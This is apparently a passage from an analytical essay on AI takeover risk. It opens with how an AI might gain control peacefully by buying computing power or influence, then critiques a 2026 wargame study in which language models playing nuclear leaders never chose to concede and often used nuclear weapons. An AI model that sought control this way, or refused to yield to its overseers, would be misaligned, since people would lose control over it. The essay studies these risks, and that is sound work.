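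Trade and property rights could make it easier for an AI system to gain control without a war, since it could use its earnings to buy computing power or influence. The absence of a war would therefore not show that people had kept control.

### Do current models concede when they are losing?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves. In each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. A side could win by gaining enough territory or by being ahead when time ran out.

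Eight of the options involved giving something up, if only symbolically, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 percent of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games.

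Deadlines greatly changed the models' behavior. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. It won six of eight games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the simulation's random accidents turned a smaller nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

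These results are only weak evidence that AI systems will not give in when they are losing. The side that chose the more aggressive option generally gained territory, so a concession usually brought a player closer to defeat. The instructions also discouraged backing down, warning in one scenario that allies would defect and in another that the side that hesitated would face annihilation.

Payne considers whether the Cold War setting shaped the results, and replies that the models behaved very differently in the same setting. That is a good reason to think the setting didn't cause their differences, but all three models refused to concede, and their shared rules and instructions could explain why.

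Neither side in the games was clearly stronger. One had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), and the other had more army divisions (140 to 16). So the games did not test whether a model would give in to an opponent it knew would win.

A model could also give way without choosing a concession. In one game GPT-5.2 played against itself, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The losing side accepted its losses instead of escalating, although Payne's count of concessions does not include this.

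Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. A closer test of capitulation would give one side an obvious, overwhelming advantage and let the other keep something by conceding. Even then, a model playing the leader of an invented country might behave differently from an AI system bargaining over its own future.
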